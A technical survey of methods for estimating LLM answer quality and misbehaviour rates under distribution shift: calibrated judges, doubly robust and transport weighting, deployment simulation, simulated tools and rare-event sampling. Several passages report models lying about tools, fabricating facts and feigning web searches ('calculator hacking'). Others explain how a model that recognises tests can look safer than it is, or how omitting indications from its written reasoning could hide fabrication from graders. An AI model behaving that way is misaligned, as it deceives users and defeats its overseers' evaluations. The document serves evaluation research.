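Landesberg and Narayan tested the transport condition by comparing calibrated scores with GPT-5's ratings on a sample of each policy's answers. The second run, the changed instructions and the larger model all passed. The unhelpful policy failed because the judge overestimated its quality by 0.31. It was still correctly ranked last, but the estimate of its quality was useless.

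The check needs labels from the policy under evaluation, and Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 per policy. The pharmacy has none before launch. Even with 50, a pass would be weak evidence against bias. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a standard error of 0.028, and a test at the usual 5% level would miss a bias of 0.05 more than half the time.

A judge can also fail the check by favouring its own answers. When GPT-4o mini judged its own code, it overrated it by 0.065 on average, compared with the results of unit tests.

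### Calibration curves against error rates

A separate experiment compared the calibration curve with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses the judge's error rates. It used 9,999 human preferences between pairs of Arena answers, and three policies instructed to be verbose, terse or contrarian. The judge was GPT-4o mini, whose Youden's $J$ averaged about 0.41. The curve's typical error was 0.004, while Rogan–Gladen's was 0.061 at its best threshold. The curve's intervals were also nine times narrower. Rogan–Gladen discards the judge's confidence and is sensitive to a low $J$.

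That comparison used calibration data with the same share of positive outcomes as the test data. Landesberg and Narayan then changed the share in the calibration data only, leaving the test data at 51%. With 30% in the calibration data, the curve's estimate was 0.14 too low, and with 70% it was 0.14 too high. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.007.

The second result is more relevant to a new domain. The team is trying to estimate the share of acceptable answers there, so it can't choose calibration data with the same share. In this experiment, roughly 70% of the difference in balance carried over into the estimate. The pharmacy's share is 12.5 points below that of general chat, so a curve this sensitive would put the estimate almost nine points too high.

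However, the design favours Rogan–Gladen because it changes only the balance of outcomes and leaves the judge's error rates the same, as the correction assumes. At the pharmacy, both the balance of outcomes and the error rates change.

### New conversations and new raters

Guerdan and colleagues test a shift much closer to the pharmacy's. They have a language model rate an answer as a person of a given age, gender and background would. A regression model then predicts human ratings from this persona rating, the rater's characteristics and an embedding of the conversation.

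They built two test sets from real conversations:

- **PRISM** supplied 1,000 conversations. In the source, the organisers had prompted users to discuss controversial topics, and in the target users chose freely. GPT-5 gave each answer 50 helpfulness ratings from 1 to 100, which stood in for human ratings.
- **DICES** supplied 300 conversations with 25 human ratings each, on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 4. Source conversations contained one type of harm, and target conversations contained several.

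The mix of raters also changed, from that in DICES to that of the US population. Guerdan and colleagues deleted some source ratings to imitate raters who drop out. For the main results, they made persona ratings by adding a known bias and random error to the true ratings. The data are therefore semi-synthetic, with real text but a controlled shift, and the true target average is known.

The table averages over 40 trials in each of many settings. Errors are in points on each dataset's own scale.

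| Estimator | PRISM: error | PRISM: coverage | DICES: error | DICES: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of source ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Importance weighting | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Persona ratings alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Regression on persona ratings | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned (PPI++) | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| Recalibrated version (RePPI) | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
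| Doubly robust, ratio of two fitted models | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, Riesz loss | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The doubly robust estimator with Riesz-loss weights had the smallest error and the best coverage on both datasets. On DICES, its coverage was 86%, compared with 32% when the weights came from a ratio of two fitted models.

Two of the largest errors can be explained. The ten-point error of the persona ratings on PRISM matches the bias that Guerdan and colleagues added, 0.1 of the scale. The 25-point error of importance weighting probably comes from not normalising the weights. If the average rating is 70 and the weights average 0.64 instead of 1, the estimate falls by 25 points. The doubly robust estimator applies its weights to residuals, which are mostly small, so the same mistake changes its estimate much less.

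The shift had little effect on the quantity being estimated. Averaging the source ratings on PRISM gave an error of 1.3 points out of 100, while doing the same at the pharmacy would give an error of 12.5. Guerdan and colleagues varied the shift by mixing target conversations into the source sample, which also improves overlap. Ratings came from the same process on both sides, so the assumption of stable ratings was true by design.

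Coverage also depended on persona quality, reaching its nominal level on PRISM and DICES only when persona ratings correlated with the true ones at 0.65 or higher. Actual models had lower correlations on DICES, at 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini. The doubly robust intervals still contained the true value much more often than RePPI's with every model tried, and several models gave about the same coverage as artificial persona ratings with a correlation of 0.6.

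On a third, fully synthetic dataset, some of the simpler estimators improved as more raters dropped out, because the remaining raters' average rating happened to be closer to the target's. A method that makes no correction can do well on a test by luck, so a single successful comparison is weak evidence for it.

### Matching answers in embedding space

OTROPE, the method of Xiang and colleagues, replaces probability ratios with weights from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from one arrangement to another at the lowest total cost. Each of the $N$ new answers carries a mass of $1/N$, and the method assigns that mass to rated old answers. If $c_{ij}$ is the distance between old answer $i$ and new answer $j$ in the embedding, it solves

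$$\min_{w,\;\Gamma\ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,c_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i\Gamma_{ij}=\frac1N,\quad \sum_j\Gamma_{ij}=w_i$$

Here $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the mass that passes between the two answers, and $w_i$ is the resulting weight of old answer $i$. The weights add up to 1, and OTROPE applies them to the old answers' residuals as in the doubly robust formula. In practice, a smoothing term spreads each new answer's mass over several neighbours.

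In the dosing example, the old model adds a warning to 20% of its answers and the new model to 70%. Raters accept 90% of answers with a warning and 40% of those without. If a judge ignores warnings and predicts 0.70 for every answer, the average residuals are +0.20 with a warning and −0.30 without. If the embedding separates the two kinds of answer, the old answers with a warning receive a total weight of 0.7 and those without receive 0.3. The correction is then 0.7 × 0.20 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.05, which gives the correct estimate of 0.75. Without weights, the correction would be −0.20 and the estimate 0.50. An embedding that recorded only the topic would give about the same wrong estimate, because the weights would not distinguish answers with a warning from those without.

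Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value, but the convergence they guarantee is very slow in high dimensions. One term in the error bound shrinks like $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of new answers and $d$ is the dimension of the embedding. They used 128 dimensions on real data, where the term is 0.95 with 1,000 new answers and 0.90 with a million, so the support for the method has to come from experiments.

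In simulations, the method was much more accurate than the alternatives. For a moderate shift, its average error was 1.0, compared with 4.0 for prediction-powered inference and 6.4 for the doubly robust estimator with estimates based on true density ratios. However, the embedding in those simulations consisted of exactly the two quantities that determined the rating, and no team would know those in advance.

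Xiang and colleagues used real human preferences from Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, to estimate how often people prefer a model's answer to an opponent's. On Arena, the rated answers came from Koala 13B, a weak early model, and the new ones from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. On RewardBench 2, the rated answers came from three Llama and Qwen models, and the new ones from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alone or mixed with human-written answers. Five small open models acted as judges, and a small network trained on the rated answers combined their verdicts.

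The table gives the average absolute error in the win rate over ten runs. For OTROPE, the standard deviation across runs is in brackets. Token probabilities were unavailable, so the weighting and doubly robust methods used a classifier's odds instead.

| Method | RewardBench 2: Claude and human | RewardBench 2: Claude | Arena: GPT-4 | Arena: GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
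| Doubly robust | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| PPI++ | 0.116 | 0.138 | 0.301 | 0.196 |
| OTROPE | 0.071 (0.046) | 0.103 (0.077) | 0.049 (0.018) | 0.010 (0.007) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as sole judge | 0.164 | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.228 |

The classifier's weights seem to have had little effect on Arena. GPT-4's true win rate was 0.755 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 0.607. If importance weighting underestimated both, as it would by staying near Koala's results, its estimates were 0.341 and 0.335, which barely distinguish the two models. The doubly robust estimator with those weights was about as accurate as prediction-powered inference, which uses no weights. PPI++ had larger errors because it stays closer to the old model's average.

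OTROPE had the smallest average error in every column, but its error varied widely between runs on RewardBench 2. For Claude alone, its error averaged 0.103 over ten runs, and a run one standard deviation worse would have an error of 0.18, higher than every competitor's average except importance weighting's. The standard error of OTROPE's average is about 0.024, so its lead over the doubly robust estimator, which averaged 0.125, could be due to chance.

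Each run for Claude drew 1,400 of the same 1,408 rated comparisons, so the data hardly varied between runs. Most of the spread must therefore come from random steps in the fitting or from extreme sensitivity to a few examples, although Xiang and colleagues attribute it to the use of several models as the old policy. The overlap in data also means we can learn little from the other methods' very small spreads (0.001 to 0.008 on RewardBench 2) about how much their results would vary with fresh ratings.

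An ablation on the mixed Claude and human answers supports combining the judges' predictions with transport weights. The error was 0.256 with the judges alone, 0.258 with transport weights applied directly to the ratings, and 0.071 with both. OTROPE also beat DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model than any of the five judges, but DeepSeek's verdicts were not corrected with human ratings. Prediction-powered inference also beat DeepSeek in all four columns, so the human ratings explain much of OTROPE's advantage over it.

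To see how much the embedding mattered, Xiang and colleagues replaced it with TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and word pairs and gives rarer ones more weight. OTROPE no longer won every comparison on Arena:

| Judges' verdicts combined by | New model | Doubly robust | Prediction-powered inference | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | GPT-4 | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| Trained network | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
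| Majority vote | GPT-4 | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.114 |
| Majority vote | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.007 |

With the trained network, all three methods did better on word counts than on the neural embedding. For GPT-4, the error of prediction-powered inference fell from 0.086 with the embedding to 0.028 with word counts. This method uses no weights, so the improvement must have come from better predictions by the network, which takes the text representation as input. In this experiment, the choice of representation mattered more than the choice between some of the estimators, and a team without target ratings has no direct way to tell which representation is better.

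### Two months of change on one website

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* uses a shift that nobody designed. It divides Chatbot Arena comparisons from spring 2023 into three periods with no users in common:

- 2,816 comparisons from late April and early May, with people's votes
- 3,590 from the rest of May, with labels from a panel of six language-model judges
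- 1,499 from late May to late June, with the votes hidden until the analysis was complete

The study trains a score on the judges' labels to predict which answer wins, then estimates how well that score would predict people's votes in the last period. It measures this by AUC, the chance that the score is higher for a comparison that answer A won than for one it lost. The AUC evaluates the judge-based score and does not estimate average quality.

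| Estimate | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted votes only | 0.796 | 0.786 to 0.807 |
| Early votes, reweighted | 0.841 | 0.803 to 0.878 |
| Predicted votes with a weighted correction from early votes | 0.825 | 0.793 to 0.857 |
| The same, with a second correction from the judges' labels | 0.848 | 0.814 to 0.881 |
| Actual votes, revealed afterwards | 0.812 | 0.789 to 0.834 |

The full method, with both corrections, gives the estimate furthest from the revealed AUC, but the study warns that the two numbers measure different things. With the second correction, the method estimates the AUC of the score that unlimited judge labels would produce. The revealed AUC is for the score fitted to 3,590 labels, which would normally be somewhat worse. A team planning to use the fitted score needs that score's AUC.

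The estimate with only the human correction is a fairer comparison because it also takes the fitted score as given. It was off by 0.013, and its interval contained the revealed value. Predicted votes alone were off by 0.016, and their much narrower interval excluded the revealed value. The correction barely changed the size of the error here, but it widened the interval to better reflect the uncertainty.

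The early votes covered the last period poorly. A classifier separated the two periods with an AUC of 0.80, the largest weight was 55, and the effective sample size was 428 out of 2,816. Even this much overlap required limiting the study to comparisons between model families present throughout, which made up 49.5% of the eligible comparisons in the last period. The result therefore doesn't cover newly arrived families, whose style is most likely to be unfamiliar to a judge. The judges also labeled the conversations retrospectively, and most of the judges are newer than the conversations, so they may have seen some of the conversations in training.

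### Why the doubly robust correction helps in one study and not another

| Study | What changed | Source of the true ratings | Effect of the doubly robust correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landesberg and Narayan | The model | GPT-5 | No gain, with standard errors three times as large |
| Guerdan and colleagues | Conversations, raters and dropout | GPT-5 for PRISM, people for DICES | Smallest errors and best coverage |
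| Xiang and colleagues | The model | People | Little gain with a classifier's weights, more with transport weights |
| *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* | Requests and models, over time | People | Similar error, better interval |

The correction is worthwhile when the bias it removes outweighs the noise it adds.

The benchmark by Landesberg and Narayan had little bias to remove. The calibrated judge passed the transport check for every new policy except the unhelpful one, which the error figures exclude. The weights came from unreliable token probabilities for whole answers. Landesberg and Narayan's explanation is that the old answers contribute noise when overlap is poor.

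How the estimator was built is probably just as important. Its residual is the difference between two versions of the same calibration curve, one fitted to all the labels and one with some left out, rather than a rating minus a prediction. The two versions are nearly identical and depend on the same judge score, so even perfect weights could not turn their difference into a correction for answers that the judge overrates. Raw weights could still multiply that difference into a large error, which fits the drop in ranking accuracy to 78.3%. The benchmark is good evidence against using token-probability weights for long answers, but weak evidence against doubly robust estimation in general.

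Guerdan and colleagues worked under the opposite conditions. Their regression was persistently biased in the target, its residuals used actual ratings, and the weights depended on only 15 embedding dimensions and a few facts about the rater. On PRISM, the correction widened the intervals from 0.91 to 1.68 points but cut the error from 0.83 to 0.46.

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* reports the same pattern in census data. Predictions alone gave an AUC of 0.707 for a score meant to identify higher earners. A weighted correction using true labels for only 447 people raised the estimate to 0.838, and the value once the labels were revealed was 0.855. On Arena, the same kind of correction had little error to remove because the predictions were already close.

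If the pharmacy keeps the same model, its case resembles the one Guerdan and colleagues tested, because the judge has a known bias on dosing answers and the weights depend only on the kind of request. If the developer also updates the model, the team can score the new model's answers and still weight the old residuals by kind of request alone. This avoids the need for token probabilities, but it assumes that the judge's average error on each kind of request is the same for both models. None of the four studies deliberately changed the raters' standards between source and target, so they don't show how large the estimators' errors become when pharmacists are stricter than chat users.

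## Replaying and simulating a deployment

The estimators tested so far learn from ratings of old answers. A developer with logs of real conversations can also have the candidate model answer them again and count how often it misbehaves. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call this deployment simulation. They work at OpenAI, which published the method in June 2026 and compared its forecasts with what its models did after release. The procedure has five steps:

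1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody tracks yet.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and have a language model count how often it occurs. That share is the forecast.
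5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare.

The forecast for behaviour $c$ is

$$\hat r_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_c(h_i,y_i),\qquad h_i\sim D_{\text{old}},\quad y_i\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is a conversation up to a user's message, $D_{\text{old}}$ is the mix of such conversations with the current model, $y_i$ is the candidate's answer, and $g_c$ is 1 if the grader finds the behaviour. This is the direct method applied to real requests, with a language model as the grader. It assumes that people will have similar conversations with the new model.

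The candidate model writes only the last answer in each conversation, so the forecast covers how it continues conversations that users had with the current model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

To use the method, the pharmacy would need conversations from a pilot or customers' earlier messages to its staff. Replaying chat logs would forecast only how the new model behaves in chat.

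### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last answer in each conversation for 20 behaviours, from sexual content to lying about tools.

The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they made the final forecasts without knowing the results. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

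The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI also tests its models on difficult prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. Over three launches, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model gave any unsafe answers, so the measured rate stayed at zero. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, little better than guessing.

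The count of 13 is based on the changes that later occurred, but at launch a team knows only the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, eight of the 20 forecasts differed from the previous model's rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of those eight were in the right direction. The table shows three of the better forecasts and three of the worse ones, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
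|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between forecast and observed rates across 60 pairs of behaviour and launch, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. These figures are less informative than they look, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2, with a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for both.

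The registered test also failed to show that simulation beats "no change" overall ($p=0.66$). The test scored each forecast by the probability it gave the observed counts, so common behaviours had the most influence. The simulation gained a lot on lying about tools, but it lost slightly more on fabricated facts and lost further on calculator hacking. It was closer than "no change" on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. Replaying conversations therefore adds noise when behaviour is stable, which a team has to accept in order to learn about the changes.

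The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The rate was forecast to fall sharply, but it more than tripled and ended 21 times higher than predicted. The behaviour had first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before that release. This is the only new misbehaviour they know of in the period, so it is limited evidence of what the audit can find.

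### Unfaithful environments and shifted conversations

A forecast can miss because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. Write $r(\text{new}\to\text{old})$ for the rate when the new model answers conversations from the old deployment, $r(\text{new}\to\text{new})$ for the rate when it replays conversations from its own deployment, and $r(\text{new})$ for its observed rate. Then

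$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed}}=\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})}{r(\text{new}\to\text{new})}\times\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{new})}{r(\text{new})}$$

The first ratio measures the effect of shifted conversations, and the second measures the effect of an unfaithful environment. If one is above 1 and the other is below, they partly cancel.

For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software that serves users, and they have since fixed that difference.

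A team can check the environment before launch by replaying the current model on its own past conversations and comparing the rates of behaviour in the replay with those observed in deployment. If the replay gives half the observed rate of some behaviour, the forecast for the new model is probably too low as well. Doubling the forecast would be reasonable if the flaw in the environment affects both models in the same way.

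The shift in conversations had a small effect partly because these were successive models in one product. Even within that product, rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although updates to the system's instructions explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

### What a shared grader leaves untested

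The same graders measure both the forecast and the outcome, so any mistake they make in both cancels in the comparison. Close agreement is therefore evidence that the forecast predicts the graders' verdicts, but not that those verdicts are right.

If a grader misses half the cases before and after release, the forecast can exactly match the measured rate after release while both are half the true rate. False alarms can make a bad forecast look good. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 50 answers in every 100,000, and the true rate per 100,000 is 5 in the replay and 20 after release. The measured rates are about 55 and 70, so a fourfold error looks like a factor of 1.3.

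Some of the graders also depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, they count a fact as fabricated if the answer presents it as true but the reasoning indicates otherwise. If a new model stopped writing down such indications, both the forecast and the measured rate would fall, even if it fabricated facts just as often. The pharmacy would need pharmacists to rate a sample of answers to find out whether the graders measure the rate it cares about.

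### Replaying public conversations

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) comes closest to testing the method across a real gap between domains. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected from April 2023 to May 2024 from people who shared their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had five newer models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write the last answers, then compared the rates of 19 behaviours with those in ChatGPT's private traffic. The WildChat conversations were simple, and about two-thirds had at most two user messages.

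For GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when Williams and colleagues replayed recent private conversations. Over all five models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11. An estimate of 10 cases per 100,000 answers could therefore mean anything from about 1 to 110. That range is precise enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but too imprecise for most launch thresholds.

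The replays ranked models moderately well. In pairwise comparisons of the three GPT-5 models, the replays correctly showed which model misbehaved less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked all five models on each behaviour, the correlation with the ranking in private traffic averaged 0.57. The replays also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in its real deployment, even though the conversations came from models that predate the behaviour.

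Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours connected with agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the other behaviours. That number is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all eight misalignment behaviours, which include these six, so a few rates near zero may have inflated it. A second measure, based on likelihood, also showed significantly larger errors for the six. Old chats contain few of the long tasks in which such failures arise.

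Outside auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error on the misalignment behaviours from 3.6 to 4.0, and accuracy fell most on concealed uncertainty.

In another comparison, Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge 15 models' answers to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Across the 11 models also ranked by Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. They point out that both rankings may mostly reflect common failures such as hallucination, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare, severe failures.

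WildChat and ChatGPT still differ less from each other than chat does from a pharmacy deployment. Both consist of general conversation, and the graders applied the same standards to both, so there was no rating shift.

### When models recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 1% of answers when it doesn't suspect a test and in 0.1% when it does. If it recognises a share $a$ of the test items, the measured rate is

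$$(1-a)\times 1\%+a\times 0.1\%$$

With $a=0.99$, the test measures a rate of 0.11%. If the model mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in deployment is 0.96%, almost nine times as high. Adding more test items would not reduce this bias. In the terms used earlier, the test causes an answer shift.

Williams and colleagues measured recognition with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and searched that reasoning for any discussion of how others oversee the model. In the table, scheming means covertly pursuing other goals, and reward hacking means gaming the way a task is scored.

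| Conversations | Copy calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four capability tests | 98.9% to 100% | 0% | 0.8% to 29% |

Replayed conversations were close to real ones on the first measure, and explicit statements about tests were very rare in both. The ordinary tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. A pharmacist writing test questions could easily make them recognizable too by describing a patient as a textbook would, whereas customers tend to leave out their age, their other medicines and the name of the tablet.

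The first measure shows only that a model can recognise a test when asked, not how much that recognition changes its behaviour. These percentages alone therefore can't correct the result of an ordinary test, but they are a reason to prefer real conversations where those exist.

### Simulating tools for agents

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and the state of those files at the time is often lost. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harms the team wants to forecast.

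Williams and colleagues had a second language model invent the tool results. They took about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI staff had used GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each. The simulator, also GPT-5.4, had four aids:

- the original session, so that an identical call could get an identical result
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
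- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To test realism, GPT-5.4 was given a real turn and a simulated one and asked which was real. It picked the simulated turn 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them. A perfect simulation would be picked 50% of the time.

This result depends on how good the detective is. The detective was the same model as the simulator, and the team had tuned the instructions for both over eight rounds. A simulator can also look realistic in nearly every session while leaving out the occasional network failure that leads an agent to misbehave. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior, and they gave the simulator the original session partly so that it could reproduce those failures.

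Comparing misbehaviour rates is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools, OpenAI found that the misbehaviour rates were roughly within the error bars of those in the real sessions. This check is less informative about GPT-5.5, which may make tool calls that have no counterpart in the original session.

### World models

A world model takes simulation further by learning from logged episodes how the whole environment responds. Liu and colleagues built one in June 2026 as an alternative to importance weighting, because their weights for shopping and household agents became unusable. It represents each observation, such as a web page, as 64 numbers. A diffusion model generates the numbers for the next observation from the history and the agent's latest action, starting with random noise and gradually removing it. An adapter translates these numbers into a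 form the agent can read, the agent acts, and the cycle repeats for up to 30 steps. Other parts of the model predict the reward and when the episode ends.

The five versions of each agent again differ in their share of random actions, and the table gives the lowest and highest scores among them. The rank correlation uses estimates averaged over five random seeds, and the last column gives the correlations for single seeds.

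| Task | Real scores | Estimated scores | Rank correlation | Single seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by search | 0.065 to 0.165 | 0.364 to 0.508 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Laboratory | 0.016 to 0.141 | 0.474 to 0.589 | 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| Household, first agent | 0 to 0.153 | 0.537 to 0.554 | 0.67 | −0.10 to 0.82 |
| Household, second agent | 0 to 0.250 | 0.767 to 0.792 | 0.80 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
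| Shopping | 0.032 to 0.085 | 0.458 to 0.484 | 0.90 | −0.10 to 1.00 |

Including a sixth comparison that pooled two question-answering agents, the rank correlation averaged 0.82, far higher than for any of the weighted estimates. But the estimated scores were much too high, so a team can't use them to judge whether an agent meets a launch threshold. One likely reason for the high scores is that Liu and colleagues repeated successful episodes five times in the training data because successes were rare.

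The ranking test was also easy in one respect, because an estimator built only on the assumption that random actions lower the score would rank the versions almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues found this flaw in one of the older methods they tested. That method scored about 0.9 on every task before they corrected it and averaged 0.10 afterward. The world model doesn't have this assumption built in, but comparing agents that differ in skill would be a harder test.

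**Errors compound over steps.** Suppose that at each step the model's distribution of the next observation differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. One can then run the real and simulated environments side by side so that they agree with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as they have agreed so far. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and the model predicts it correctly for any given episode, then after $T$ steps

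$$|\hat V-V|\;\le\;1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\;\le\;T\varepsilon$$

With an error of 2% per step, the bound is 18% after 10 steps and 45% after 30. For an agent that makes 300 tool calls, an error of 0.1% per call gives 26%. The bound grows more slowly than importance weights, which grow exponentially, but running more simulated episodes doesn't reduce it. The per-step error may also grow during an episode, because a simulation that has drifted from the logged episodes reaches situations with little training data.

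Generating each observation as a whole prevents an early wrong word from spoiling the rest of that observation, but errors can still carry over to later steps. Liu and colleagues also found no consistent relation between the model's errors on held-out data and the accuracy of its estimates, so a team can't rely on those errors to choose the best version of the model.

### Failures too rare to sample

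If $n$ independent answers contain no failures, the true rate $p$ could still be as high as the value that makes this outcome 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a thousand clean answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, and 100,000 with up to 0.003%. OpenAI puts the limit of its own simulations at about one in 200,000 messages. Below such limits, the sample average is nearly always zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that it therefore can't be used to distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

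The simplest remedy is to **oversample risky requests** and correct for this with importance weights, as in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026). Suppose 2% of pharmacy requests are about combining medicines, and the model invents an interaction in 0.5% of its answers to those requests and never elsewhere. The overall rate is then 10 per 100,000, so a random sample of 10,000 answers would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time.

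If half of the 10,000 answers instead concern combinations, the team can expect 25 cases. Each has a weight of 0.02/0.50 = 0.04, so the estimate is 25 × 0.04 / 10,000, or 10 per 100,000. The standard error falls from 10 to 2 per 100,000, as it would with 25 times as many random answers.

The gain depends on knowing where the failures are. The other 5,000 answers each have a weight of 1.96, so a single failure among them would add 20 per 100,000 to the estimate. Even if none of them fail, the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 0.06% on those requests, which would add 59 per 100,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates over several rounds which inputs fail most often and samples more of them, but still includes some ordinary inputs. If a share $\lambda$ of the sample comes from ordinary traffic, no weight can exceed $1/\lambda$.

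**Oversampling risky answers** applies the same idea to a single request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They then weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. To keep the weights manageable over long answers, they can use the altered model for only the first few tokens and let the original finish, so that each later token has a ratio of exactly 1. The method matched plain sampling's estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of about $10^{-4}$ from 500 answers. It needs access to the model's parameters, and a language model judged the harm.

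Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the risk of a harmful answer. For one request to the model Phi-4, a paraphrase raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A low rate of harmful answers on a fixed list of questions is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when customers ask the same things in their own words.

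**Splitting a rare event into stages** makes it possible to estimate the event's probability without waiting for it to occur by chance. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers. They keep the worst tenth of a first sample of prompts, generate similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeat. If 30% of prompts reach the threshold after four such stages, the probability is $0.1^4\times0.3$, or 3 in 100,000. This probability applies to an artificial distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading it as a rate in deployment. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, similarly allocate more samples to partly written answers that look likely to end in a failure.

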